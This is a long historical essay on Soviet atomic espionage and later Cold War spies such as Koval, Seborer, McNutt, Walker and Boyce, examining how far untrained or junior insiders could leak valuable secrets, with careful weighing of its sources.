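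Robert Amsterdam's *Celebrating Russia's Most Famous Atomic Spy* quotes the press release. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has a profile of Koval with more detail on his reports. The main claims are:

| Claimed delivery | Source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the sites, their work, their processes and their output | Kremlin press release, in Robert Amsterdam | Likely in outline, because it fits his access |
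| News that Oak Ridge polonium was going to Los Alamos | Lota, in Smithsonian magazine | Plausible, but from one Russian author |
| Methods of producing plutonium and polonium | Hagedorn, in the CIA review | Plausible, but from GRU material |
| A brief description of how to make polonium, received February 13, 1946 | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History | Fairly good, because it is specific and modest |
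| The "recipe" for the initiator of the first Soviet bomb | *Krasnaya Zvezda*, in Smithsonian magazine | Doubtful as stated |

The Kremlin had political reasons to praise him. Associated Press' *Russia honors Jewish Cold War spy* linked the award to an effort to boost patriotism before the December 2007 parliamentary elections. The GRU had also been competing with the former KGB for credit for the Soviet bomb. The Kremlin gave Koval's age at death as 94 when he was 92, so its staff do not seem to have checked the details carefully.

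The basic list of deliveries is still plausible, because a radiation-safety officer could hardly avoid learning the layout of the plants and could pick up a good deal about their processes.

*Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Defense Ministry's newspaper, made a much bigger claim in 2007, reporting that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed Koval's recipe. "Recipe" might mean the initiator's design or only the preparation of its polonium. Koval is an unlikely source for the design. Los Alamos designed the initiator, and the Soviet drawing that Wellerstein found, dated January 28, 1946, already showed one. The GRU received Koval's description of polonium manufacture sixteen days later. He may have sent earlier reports, but Moscow also had a source at Los Alamos, Fuchs. The claim is more believable if the newspaper meant the polonium, because Fuchs was a theoretical physicist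 and had less reason to know how Dayton purified it.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, makes the narrower claim that Koval's knowledge of the polonium helped the Soviets connect the work at Oak Ridge with the work at Los Alamos. Hagedorn goes further and writes that Koval's information let Soviet scientists skip certain slow and expensive experiments. That could well be true of polonium chemistry, but only Soviet laboratory records could show which experiments they skipped.

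Robert Norris, the biographer of General Groves, says that the first Soviet design was a carbon copy of the Nagasaki bomb. This shows that espionage helped, but the design could have come from Fuchs alone. The Dayton Daily News credits Koval and one other spy with putting the Soviets at least five years ahead of predictions. But in October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the test came about four years early at most.

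Koval's reports are missing from the public record. *American Who Infiltrated the Manhattan Project for the Soviets Honored in Russia* (HistoryNet, 2008) says that Holloway found no trace of them, an estimated hundred pages, in seven volumes of published documents on the Soviet atomic project. Venona and Vassiliev's notes don't supply them either. No public document shows a Soviet scientist using one of Koval's reports.

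The sources also give different names for Koval's contact. The museum calls his Oak Ridge contact Farraday and his Dayton contact Clyde, both code names, but Lota says Clyde passed on the Oak Ridge information as well. The NewsTalkers' *'Sleeper Agent' Review*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* review, identifies Koval's handler in New York as Arthur Adams. FBI agents who searched Adams's hotel room found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Koval may have written them, but Adams could have got them from somebody else. The names may belong to different people in one network, since Koval used his leave to meet his handlers in New York.

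### How he passed the security check

Koval served in the Army under his real name. On his induction papers, he listed his classes at Columbia University, where he had studied chemistry in 1941, but left out his Moscow degree. He also claimed that his parents were dead and invented jobs in Iowa and New York to cover his years in the Soviet Union. When the family left the United States in 1932, only his father had needed a passport, so as far as American officials knew, George had never been abroad.

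A visit to Sioux City would probably have exposed him. The neighbors knew about his politics, and his father had held a post in a communist organization there. In 1936 the editor of a communist Yiddish-language newspaper in New York had told his readers about meeting the Kovals in Birobidzhan. A telephone call to one of the invented employers might also have exposed him. The CIA reviewer concludes that nobody did more than the most cursory check.

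The Army's vetting could be much more thorough. Schoke remembered investigators questioning many of his relatives and old family friends when he joined the project, and he could not understand how Koval had got through. Koval may have passed partly because Groves did not trust the FBI to vet his people and used Army officers instead. Counterintelligence was also looking mainly for German agents, and the project badly needed technicians.

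Jon Lellenberg, a retired Defense Department official, suggested another reason, that the Allies put talent ahead of a clean record. He was thinking of Oppenheimer, whose left-wing connections the Army knew about and accepted. Schoke's group leader had briefly belonged to the Communist Party in college and still got his clearance. But this does not explain Koval's case, because the Army did not know he was a risk and so never had to weigh that risk against his talent.

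### Was the placement luck?

In a paper on the case, Norris argued that neither the Soviets nor anyone else could have planned Koval's route into the project, and called it "just a lucky hit for the GRU."

The best evidence that the GRU did not plan Koval's assignment to Oak Ridge is that it had wanted to keep him out of the Army. According to Lota, his handlers believed that military service would interfere with his work on chemical weapons, so Raven Electric got him a deferment. Hagedorn thinks that by early 1942 Koval may have expected Moscow to call him home. She also considers his assignment to Oak Ridge an ordinary Army personnel decision. The GRU could not have known that the Army would close the City College program, or that Koval would be among the few students who escaped the infantry.

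Duane Weise, another classmate, thought there were too many coincidences and suggested, only as a hypothesis, that Koval was a double agent. The FBI's search for Koval in the 1950s makes this less likely, unless the FBI did not know about the arrangement. Coincidences are also less surprising in a case that became famous because of them. Few people would have heard of a GRU agent whom the Army had sent to an ordinary infantry company, and Putin would not have given him a medal.

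Norris seems right about the posting, but luck explains less of what followed. Moscow already knew something about the American atomic program when Koval enrolled at Columbia in 1941, and Hagedorn believes he went there partly to get close to the university's physicists. The project was asking the Army for soldiers with technical skills, and Koval had far more training than he admitted, so he was much more likely than a random soldier to end up at a place like Oak Ridge. The GRU also had a network in New York that could handle his reports once he was there. It had already trained a chemist whom the Army was likely to want, so it did not need to choose his workplace.

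### Rank and training

Koval's military ranks didn't reflect what he could understand. He never rose above sergeant in the American Army and left the Soviet Army as a private, but he had studied engineering in Iowa and New York and chemistry in Moscow, and the GRU had taught him what to collect. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, calls him a sleeper agent and a professional officer. The CIA reviewer accepts only the second description, because Koval was an active intelligence officer throughout his time in the United States.

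Koval is a poor precedent for the untrained worker because he could look at a chemical process and work out what it was for. Greenglass had to piece together the bomb's design from overheard conversations and got parts of it wrong. Schoke drew the same contrast between Greenglass and Fuchs, who had a doctorate and could more easily understand what he saw.

Some of the information Koval reportedly delivered took little education to collect, though. Anyone with his access could have drawn a plan of the buildings or copied output figures from a log. Describing how to purify polonium, however, requires knowing which steps matter. An untrained man in the same job might have sent Moscow useful facts about where the plants were and how much they produced, but he would have had trouble explaining how to build one.

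Koval is a much stronger precedent for a trained person in a low-ranking job. An organization that decides how closely to watch people by their rank or job title would have underestimated him. The usual check of his qualifications would not have helped much, because employers verify the degrees an applicant claims, and Koval was hiding one.

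## 1944–1951: Other junior sources, and the verdict that ordinary employees mattered little

When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its verdict on the average employee in April 1951, its staff counted four betrayers with access to atomic secrets: Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Canadian project who had fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. The count omits Koval, as well as Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician at Los Alamos, and Russell McNutt, a civil engineer who helped design a plant at Oak Ridge. Neither Seborer nor McNutt directed research, so their cases are a reasonable test of the verdict.

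### Oscar Seborer and the detonating circuit

Seborer came from a family of Polish Jewish immigrants in New York with many ties to the Communist Party. He was studying electrical engineering when he joined the Army in October 1942. The Army assigned him to the SED, sent him to Oak Ridge, and in December 1944 moved him to Los Alamos as a private and physics laboratory assistant.

Seborer's group there worked on the detonating circuit, the implosion bomb's electrical firing unit, and developed electronics for measuring test explosions. In April 1945 the group lent him to the team preparing to measure the first atomic test, and he worked on the May 7 rehearsal, which used conventional explosives. His group leader asked for him back that day. On May 19 the test director wrote that he would be "extremely valuable" to the measuring team, and Seborer returned to the desert to help record the shock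 in the ground. After the war he worked in the division that assembled and stockpiled the weapons, and he left the Army in early 1946.

Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, used declassified FBI files to identify Oscar Seborer as a spy. Jack Childs, a senior American communist who secretly informed for the FBI, was a friend of Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 Needleman told Childs that "Oscar was in New Mexico" and that he would not draw Childs a diagram. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed the conversation. A few weeks later Needleman wrote in a note that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," then burned the note. The claim about the formula therefore comes from an informer's memory of a note by a lawyer, who may not have known what Seborer had delivered.

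The identification itself is much firmer. Vassiliev copied a 1947 message in which Moscow described a group of sources that an Amtorg employee had organized, including three brothers. One brother, code-named Godsend, had supplied information from Los Alamos. Moscow thought he was now at a university and wanted to know whether he could go back to the laboratory. Seborer had two brothers in Needleman's circle, and in May 1947 he applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos, though he withdrew the application a month later. He left the United States in July 1951 and eventually settled in Moscow. The FBI learned about him four years after he left, too late to arrest him.

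In January 2020 the *New York Times* claimed that Seborer probably knew more than the three previously known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and that his knowledge played "a crucial role" in helping Moscow copy the bomb quickly. Carr (2020) quotes and rejects both claims in *Oscar Seborer*. The newspaper had relied on letters from 1956, when the FBI was trying to find out what Seborer could have learned. Ralph Carlisle Smith, an assistant director who had worked at the laboratory during the war, replied that someone with limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the principle of implosion from information in Seborer's postwar division.

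The principle was only a small part of what a bomb builder needed. Carr thinks Seborer would have known the detonating circuit, some measuring techniques and a little about how crews assembled the weapon. He would have known nothing about enriching uranium or producing plutonium, and not much about the physics of the explosion. Carr considers the information Seborer could reach about as valuable as what Greenglass could reach. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, also conclude that Fuchs knew far more than Seborer.

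Carr is convincing about Fuchs, but less so when he relies on the laboratory's rules to argue that Seborer probably could not have obtained design records from other divisions. Greenglass served in Seborer's division under the same rules, and he still drew a cross section of the whole bomb. But the *Times* would need evidence that Seborer delivered information as well as evidence that he had access to it, and nobody has produced a record of anything specific he handed over.

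Moscow's 1947 message even states that the NKGB had hardly used Seborer's group. Klehr and Haynes suggest he may have supplied the GRU before the NKGB took the group over in 1945. Needleman knew Arthur Adams, the GRU officer who had notes on Oak Ridge experiments in his rooms, and Seborer was at Oak Ridge until the end of 1944. They also think Seborer's contribution must have mattered, because the Soviet government gave him the Order of the Red Star in 1964. Carr calls that medal fairly common. Seborer also worked at the US Navy's main sonar research laboratory after the war, so even if he earned the medal by spying, it need not have been for atomic secrets.

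### Russell McNutt's blueprints

McNutt was the son of a founder of the Kansas Communist Party and had met Julius Rosenberg when both were young engineers. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes says Rosenberg urged McNutt to get a job with Kellex, the contractor designing the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Such a plant pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so each stage makes the gas a little richer in uranium-235.

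The NKGB called McNutt "Fogel" and later "Persian." Its files describe Persian as a civil engineer who had a wife, a child and a summer hotel near New York, and whom Rosenberg handled. Haynes describes McNutt in much the same way. According to Vassiliev's notes (2007), he supplied an assembly blueprint for one section of the plant in February 1944. That August he delivered nothing and reported that work on an experimental plant was going slowly because everyone expected big changes to the design.

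By November 1944 officials in Moscow were complaining that the New York office had recruited only one agent for the bomb project, and that he lacked "major opportunities." They added that the office was using him without his knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Haynes's account of a willing recruit. Perhaps McNutt believed he was helping fellow communists and did not know that Soviet intelligence was receiving his drawings.

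In February 1945 McNutt turned down a job at Oak Ridge. Rosenberg passed on his reasons. McNutt liked his New York apartment, and Oak Ridge had no housing for his family. He had put $20,000 into the hotel and managed it himself. The new job paid $80 a week, only $5 more than he already earned. Moscow badly wanted him to go and told the New York office to offer him extra money, appeal to his sense of civic duty, and suggest that a relative could run the hotel. McNutt still refused, this time because his wife was ill, and the company did not renew its offer.

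A Soviet officer began meeting McNutt every two weeks that March. For two months McNutt had nothing interesting to give, because he was working on standard calculations for water supply and ventilation. On May 8 he brought a plan showing where the equipment stood in building K-302, four pages of blueprints, and a supplement to the plan.

McNutt's value as a source depended heavily on what Kellex happened to assign him. He had more useful papers in May than in March, though his engineering skill had not changed. He did not need to understand uranium separation to hand over a floor plan.

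### Testing the committee's three conditions

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that large-scale Soviet espionage needed a person who met three conditions at once:

1. he was a trained scientist or specialist;
2. he had critical access to information about the project;
3. he was willing to sacrifice his own country for the Soviet Union.

The staff thought that only a few hundred of the project's roughly 200,000 people met the conditions of training and access. They included all four spies in this group, even Greenglass. Yet a few pages earlier they had called him a virtual layman with no real scientific training, to explain why he had done less damage than the others. They could include him only by counting a machinist as a "specialist", and the project had many machinists.

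Fuchs and McNutt supplied information on the same plant. Fuchs developed the theory of the plant's control system and was one of three British scientists with complete access to the diffusion research at Columbia University. The New York office reported his first delivery in the same cable as McNutt's first blueprint. Fuchs brought 50 pages to his next meeting and promised production drawings. At Los Alamos, he could attend technical meetings that cut across the divisions. McNutt could show Moscow how Kellex had laid out part of a building, while Fuchs could explain the process and answer follow-up questions.

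Theodore Hall's case shows that a source could be trained and well placed without being senior. In October 1944, aged 19, he described the gun-type bomb. He admitted that his division did not work on its construction, but said he could find out about it in detail. The Army drafted him soon afterwards and left him in the same job. In the spring of 1945 his friend Saville Sax copied Hall's notes onto newspaper in milk, which works as an invisible ink. The New York office could not make out every word but called the material very valuable. The committee's staff did not count Hall, but he meets all three of their conditions, so his case supports their argument.

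The other sources missing from the study also partly support the verdict, since all of them had more technical education than the average employee. Koval had a chemistry degree that the Army did not know about. McNutt was a qualified engineer, though he often lacked access. Seborer had some training and narrow access, but his case is weak evidence because nobody knows what he delivered.

The clearest counterexample is a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Association, whom the NKGB called "Tina." The association held papers on metallurgical work for the atomic project. In June 1945 the NKGB's London office reported that she had taken out 20 new reports and some scientific correspondence. Counting an earlier removal, she had taken more than 35 reports, which was everything on the subject in her office. She did not need to understand metallurgy to take them, and the NKGB considered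 the material valuable. It planned to return in the autumn with specially made keys to the safe.

Tina's case limits the committee's argument about the average employee to spies who had to explain the bomb themselves. Describing it, judging which facts mattered and answering questions from Soviet physicists took training, and Fuchs and Hall could do this far better than Greenglass. But a spy who could take documents mainly needed to be near them. Tina's papers covered one part of the work, so she was no substitute for Fuchs, but other secretaries must also have had safes in their offices.

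The staff also believed that Soviet intelligence had, so far as anyone knew, "slighted the ordinary atomic employee." But Vassiliev's notes show that in February 1944 the NKGB planned to place people in Knoxville and five other towns within reach of Oak Ridge, where it expected the plant's engineers and main factory workers to live. The plan seems to have achieved little. One source, code-named "Bir," took a job at Oak Ridge on Soviet instructions in December 1944, but by the following August the New York office still had not managed to contact him. The shortage of known spies among factory workers may therefore be due as much to the NKGB's difficulties in recruiting and reaching people as to how much the workers knew.

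### The estimate of 18 months

The committee's staff concluded that the four men had together advanced the Soviet atomic program by at least 18 months. Without access to Soviet records, they estimated this by asking how much further along the American project would have been if its scientists had known, early in the war, what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. The United States had built three plants to separate uranium-235, each with a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion. Fuchs had told the Soviets about that process, so their engineers could avoid many of the Americans' mistakes.

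The reasoning is sensible, but the number is uncertain. It depends on Soviet scientists having made good use of the material, and Vassiliev's notes show that as late as autumn 1945 their laboratory had barely used it. The number also includes Pontecorvo, who the staff admitted might have betrayed nothing before he fled. If so, he did not speed up the first Soviet bomb, which was tested a year before he left.

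Other estimates vary widely:

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff, 1951 | At least 18 months, for four spies | Comparison with the American project |
| Los Alamos colleagues of Fuchs, as William Laurence reported | At least a year, for Fuchs | Their knowledge of the work |
| Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer | 3 to 10 years, for Fuchs | His own conviction |
| Haynes, 2017 | "Much faster and much cheaper," with no number of years | The dead ends the Soviets could avoid |

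Laurence's upper figure would mean that without Fuchs the Soviet Union would have had no bomb until 1959, well after the 1950 to 1953 range that American intelligence had forecast in October 1946. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union already had the theory and learned from its spies which methods worked, which seems right. He goes too far when he adds that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the American project's time. They tested their bomb four years after Hiroshima, and the US Army had needed only about three years from taking over the program. A saving in money and labor is more plausible, given that the war had devastated the country. Carr also calls Fuchs's contribution decisive, but doesn't put a number on it. He cites Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapon scientists, who wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful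 to Fuchs.

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for support workers. But if the saving came mostly from knowing which methods worked, a source could have supplied some of that knowledge without understanding much physics. For example, a technician who knew what the plants were for could have reported that the Army was closing one kind and expanding another.

### What wartime security stopped and missed

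Security officers did stop some leaks. Haynes describes three cases:

- Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia and then Chicago, was spying for the GRU. FBI agents who were following Arthur Adams saw the two men meet. The Army then called Hiskey up from the reserves and sent him to rural Canada.
- Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, gave notes on his work to a Communist Party organizer and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged the organizer's house, and Weinberg lost his place in the project.
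- Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, had lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer who was posing as a diplomat. The FBI's watchers and the Army's ran into each other at the restaurant door. The project dismissed Kamen, who said he had only talked about nuclear medicine, and he may have been telling the truth.

In each case the agents were already watching the person the scientist met. They were not watching Greenglass's wife, to whom he first passed his information, or Hall's friend Sax, who carried information for him. When Sax got off the bus in Albuquerque in the spring of 1945, an immigration officer and a military representative questioned him. He said he wanted to get to know the university, and neither of them took notes in front of him.

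Vetting had some effect as well. In 1942 Hiskey offered a job to a friend who was secretly working for the NKGB. He then remembered that the friend's university had records of his communist past, and warned him that an investigation would be dangerous. Moscow later ruled the man out for the same reason. But Greenglass and Hall both got through despite having belonged to the Young Communist League, and the project accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs without further inquiry.

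The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blamed these failures partly on haste, since the project had to hire tens of thousands of people too quickly to check them thoroughly. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the FBI was not responsible for investigating the project's employees until 1947. The committee's most interesting explanation was that the project's very existence was secret. Security officers had to keep every employee, however little he knew, from alerting Germany or Japan, which left them less time to screen the few hundred people who could help the Soviet Union most. This is a good argument for checking those few hundred more carefully, but doing only that would still have missed Tina.

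Compartmentation did more to limit what each source could learn than to stop him from spying. It seems to have kept Seborer's work fairly narrow. It also helped by accident with McNutt, who refused a job at Oak Ridge partly because nobody had told him what it would be.

The rule on open safes was a weaker protection. In 1956 Smith confirmed that wartime staff at Los Alamos could leave a safe open as long as someone with authorized access to its contents was watching it. The rule suited scientists who needed their papers all day, and it would have stopped a stranger from taking them. But it depended on a busy person paying attention while trusted colleagues moved around the room. No public record shows that Seborer ever took anything from an open safe.

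The committee's staff noted that none of the four spies they studied had broken into anything, and concluded that checking people mattered more than fences or document controls. They also noted that Fuchs and Pontecorvo were known for following security rules scrupulously, so supervisors looking for carelessness would have overlooked them.

### How many sources there were

The number of known sources depends on whom one counts. The table lists people who worked in the three countries' atomic efforts and passed information about the bomb project to Soviet intelligence, according to the Soviet files, a confession or historians' research. It omits Pontecorvo because nobody has proved that he spied before he fled, Bir because the NKGB could not reach him at Oak Ridge, and Weinberg because the FBI caught him at the start.

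| Part of the project | Known sources | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer | 4 |
| Other American sites and contractors | Koval, McNutt, Hiskey | 3 |
| British and Canadian work | May, Tina, and "Eric," a professor's assistant at a Cambridge laboratory | 3 |

That makes ten people out of about 200,000, or one in 20,000. The proportion at Los Alamos was much higher. The SED and the Provisional Engineer Detachment together had about 2,300 men there. If those soldiers made up the 42 percent of the workforce in uniform, the total was about 5,500, and four spies would be roughly one worker in 1,400. The estimate is rough because the numbers come from slightly different dates and other soldiers also worked at the site.

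Five of the ten were support workers: Greenglass, Seborer, Koval, McNutt and Tina. Nearly all of the 200,000 employees were support workers, so about one support worker in 40,000 was among the ten. Fuchs and May alone were roughly one in 200 of the committee's few hundred well-informed people. The gap is so wide that the staff were probably right to worry more about scientists. But part of it exists because Soviet officers pursued physicists hardest and the FBI kept many of them under surveillance.

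Ten is also a minimum. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1955, but the public did not until 2019, and almost nothing from the GRU's own files has come out. In the summer of 1944 someone brought a top-secret document about the bomb project to the Soviet consulate in New York. Moscow found it extremely interesting and reprimanded its officers there for making no effort to identify the visitor.

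## 1960s–1980s: Guards and clerks who sold keys and documents they did not need to understand

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held that a damaging spy needed training, access and the will to betray his country. The secretary whom the NKGB called Tina had already spied without such training, but her papers covered only one part of the atomic project. Over the next four decades, American guards, clerks and communications staff supplied the KGB, the NKGB's successor, with top-secret dispatches, satellite documents and cipher machine settings, hardly any of which they needed to explain.

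### Robert Lee Johnson and the Orly vault

Jushkin's *The man who handed hundreds of American secrets to the KGB* reports that in the early 1950s Johnson, an American sergeant in Berlin, asked the Soviet garrison for asylum for himself and his Austrian mistress. He stayed in the Army, apart from a few months in 1956 and 1957, and gave the Soviets manuals and training films from missile units. In May 1961 the Army moved him to the Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly airport near Paris, which handled dispatches to and from American bases in Europe.

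Johnson worked there as a guard and sometimes worked the night shift alone. He carried envelopes out to KGB officers in a waiting car, and they photographed the contents at the Soviet embassy. To get him into the vault, the KGB copied its keys with his help and sent him a device for the last lock, according to Sparrows Lock Picks' *The Spy Who Breached NATO’s Vault*. Sparrows sells lock picks and may have embellished the technical details, but the outline is plausible.

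Accounts differ on whether the KGB steered Johnson to Orly. Jushkin writes that its Paris officers wanted an agent inside the station, searched their files for a suitable American and found Johnson's dossier. In Damn Interesting's *The Spy Who Loved Nothing*, the posting is an accident. Johnson's wife had a mental breakdown in 1960, a sympathetic officer let him transfer to the Paris area, and a colleague suggested the courier station after another application had failed. The Army historian Thompson writes in *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)* that Johnson was in frequent contact with a KGB agent from late 1959, so the Paris officers should not have needed to search their files for him, unless they did so earlier. The posting was probably luck, as Koval's was. But the KGB then urged Johnson to apply for a Top Secret clearance, and the Army gave him one.

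In 1964 the Army sent Johnson to the Pentagon, but he deserted that October and fled to Reno. His courier, a former soldier named James Mintkenbaugh, confessed to his brother, who urged him to go to the FBI. Johnson's wife confessed too, and a KGB defector supplied more information. The Attorney General announced the two men's arrests in April 1965 on charges of selling information, and a court later sentenced each to at least 25 years. Thompson does not say how much Johnson earned in roughly eleven years as a spy.

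A Defense Department spokesperson later said that if war had come before the discovery, the damage "might very well have been fatal." Nobody can test that claim, because war did not come, but Johnson took the material from a vault that held some of the most sensitive papers in Europe. He did not have to read any of it, because the KGB could photograph whatever he brought out and have its own analysts sort it.

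A similar case involved Robert Lipka, a clerk at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. At 19, he was taking classified reports off the teleprinters and delivering them to the agency's offices (Thompson, 2026, *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*). The FBI arrested him nearly thirty years later for selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

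### John Walker and the Navy's key lists

Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who rose to chief warrant officer. In 1967, deep in debt, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell what he handled at work. He supplied cipher material until he retired in 1976. By then he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who did similar work and continued to supply the material. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael.

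The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife. Walker received a life sentence, and Whitworth received 365 years and a $410,000 fine, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). Walker had earned at least a million dollars from spying. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, identifies only two other Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979 and earned that much.

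### Why a cipher key needs no explanation

The U.S. Navy sent its orders by radio, and a Soviet ship with a good receiver could record them as easily as an American one. Before sending an order, a machine scrambled the text according to a setting, called the key, that changed on a schedule. A second machine with the same setting unscrambled it. Operators looked up the setting in printed lists. Anyone with the list, the right type of machine and recordings of the messages could therefore read any of them sent under those settings.

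The Soviets quickly got both cipher keys and cipher equipment. In early January 1968, according to the website Station HYPO, Walker left keys for the KW-7 cipher machine at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside. Later that month North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, with cipher equipment aboard. *Treasonous Tides* (Ruder, 2025), a history of espionage against the US Navy, quotes an NSA study that found that together the keys and equipment would let the Soviets read naval messages for years.

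Cipher keys, like model weights, are a very different kind of secret from Greenglass's drawing of the bomb. The drawing showed Soviet engineers what to try, but they still had to calculate the curve of the lenses and build everything. It also contained his mistakes, so it was more useful when Fuchs and Hall confirmed it. A buyer can test a key without a second source by checking whether it makes the messages readable. The buyer also learns things the seller doesn't know. Officers whom Walker had never met wrote most of the Navy's messages, which described ship movements, plans and intelligence reports.

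Walker probably understood his machines well after years of working with them, but he could have sold the key lists without that knowledge. The quality of the cipher made little difference once the Soviets had the keys. The NSA thought most of the systems were secure against codebreakers, and Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, thinks they probably were. The Americans who worked on Venona did not have the keys, and they never read most of the New York NKGB's messages.

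But keys go out of date, so the Soviets needed new deliveries year after year, and each one gave the FBI another chance to catch someone. Whitworth's last usable delivery came in 1982, and Ruder writes that the Soviets lost the ability to read the messages soon afterwards.

Copying a list also leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the lists would have found none missing. Laura Heath, an Army major, studied Walker's theft of keys for the Navy's broadcasts to its ships. In her abstract, which *Masters Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) reproduces, she blames cursory background checks and the large number of people with access to the keys. She adds that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory."

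DVIDS's *Former Army Warrant Officer Arrested for Selling Cryptologic Information (15 JUL 1981)* describes a man who sold secrets before Walker did. He was paid about $131,000 in 1963 and 1964 for key lists, manuals and parts for another cipher machine. Greenglass had received $850 for his wartime deliveries, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

### How much damage Walker did

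A month after the arrests, the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the problem was "bounded." Later in 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks the number the Soviets could read was probably much higher. But he doubts most had much tactical value, because many were probably months old when the Soviets read them. He thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own weaknesses and about the next generation of American weapons.

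Ruder ranks the case as the most strategically significant in the Navy's history and gives submarines as an example. The United States tracked Soviet submarines with a network of underwater listening devices. The Soviets worked out from the decoded messages that the network existed and relied on the noise their boats made. In 1968 they began a crash program to make the boats quieter, and by 1973 the network was failing to detect some of them.

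Walker is very unlikely to have been the program's only cause, since it began within about a year of his first sale. He could have helped more once it was under way, because the Soviets would have learned from later messages which of their submarines the Americans could still hear. Ruder accepts that nobody may ever know the full extent of the advantage.

### Christopher Boyce in the TRW vault

Boyce, the son of an FBI agent, joined the California defense contractor TRW in July 1974. He first worked in a unit that controlled the distribution of classified papers. Crime Library's *Christopher Boyce & Andrew Daulton Lee* notes that he could not at first enter the "Black Vault," which held the company's most secret material. He later got a job inside it. The Los Angeles Times' *How Palos Verdes altar boys grew up to be Soviet spies* (2025) quotes an interview in which he asked, "How many kids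 can get a summer job working in an encrypted communications vault?"

Boyce began spying in 1975, according to Batvinis's *Christopher Boyce* (2015). He took dozens of documents out of the vault, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee, a drug dealer, sold them to the KGB at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. Lee brought back large sums of cash for them both. Crime Library reports that on one trip he handed over ten key cards for the KW-7, the same type of machine that Walker was selling keys for.

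The spying ended in January 1977, when Mexican police arrested Lee at the embassy with classified material on him. The FBI then arrested Boyce, and a court sentenced him to 40 years. Lee had never held a clearance, but he received a life sentence. According to a short reference entry, *Boyce, Christopher* (2010), Boyce admitted compromising two satellite systems, Rhyolite and Argus.

Satellite documents, unlike keys, have to be studied before they are useful. But a manual contains the explanations of the engineers who wrote it, and the KGB could give it to Soviet engineers to read, so a clerk who stole one delivered far more than he could have written down himself.

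Boyce gave several reasons for spying. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had been in total disagreement with the direction of Western society. According to the press report *Boyce/Lee Case*, he said at his trial that he had written a statement about a supposed CIA deception and wanted it made public through a contact of Lee's father. That does not explain the key cards, which were very useful to the KGB but not something a newspaper could use. He also testified that "security at TRW was a joke" and that people regularly brought liquor into the code room. He had an interest in blaming his employer, but his success in emptying part of the vault as a clerk supports his claim that security was poor.

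Not every seller could judge which documents were valuable. In 1986 Robert Haguewood, a sailor with money troubles, sold half of a training manual and some other papers to an undercover detective for $360. Ruder notes that the Navy had declassified the manual years earlier. A worker who does not understand his material may steal the wrong thing, unless the buyer tells him what to take or, as at Orly, photographs whatever he brings.

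### Clayton Lonetree and the Moscow embassy

Lonetree was one of 23 Marine guards at the US embassy in Moscow. *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), from the American diplomatic history association ADST, dates the start of his case to the Marine Corps Ball of November 1985, where Violetta Seina seduced him. She was a KGB agent already working on the embassy's support staff, as a telephone operator and translator. Marines were not allowed to form such relationships. In January 1986 she took him to meet her "Uncle Sasha," a KGB officer.

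Lonetree told the KGB about the embassy's intelligence staff and their rooms, and gave it documents from bags of paper meant for burning. He received several thousand dollars. In March 1986 he moved to the embassy in Vienna, where he drank heavily, and in December he turned himself in to the CIA's station chief. He had spied for less than a year. A military court convicted him on August 21, 1987 and sentenced him to 30 years, of which he served nine, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022). Ruder puts the conviction in August 1986, but that would have been before Lonetree confessed.

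Early claims about the case went much further. A Marine Corps charge sheet alleged that Lonetree and another guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, had let Soviet agents into the embassy at night many times and given them access to cipher equipment. *Moonlighting in Moscow?*, a contemporary press report, suggested the damage might rival or exceed the Walkers'. Bill Gertz of the *Washington Times* quoted an unnamed official who called the case one of the most serious intelligence failures in American history.

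Most of the case collapsed within months. The Los Angeles Times' *Methods of Interrogators Under Fire in Sex-Spy Case* (1987) reports that the Marine Corps dropped every espionage charge against Bracy that June, and that the investigators were criticized for their methods. According to Ruder, the wider investigation rested on one person's false confession. It grew to include hundreds of interviews and polygraph tests, but only Lonetree stood trial, in a case Ruder calls strategically insignificant.

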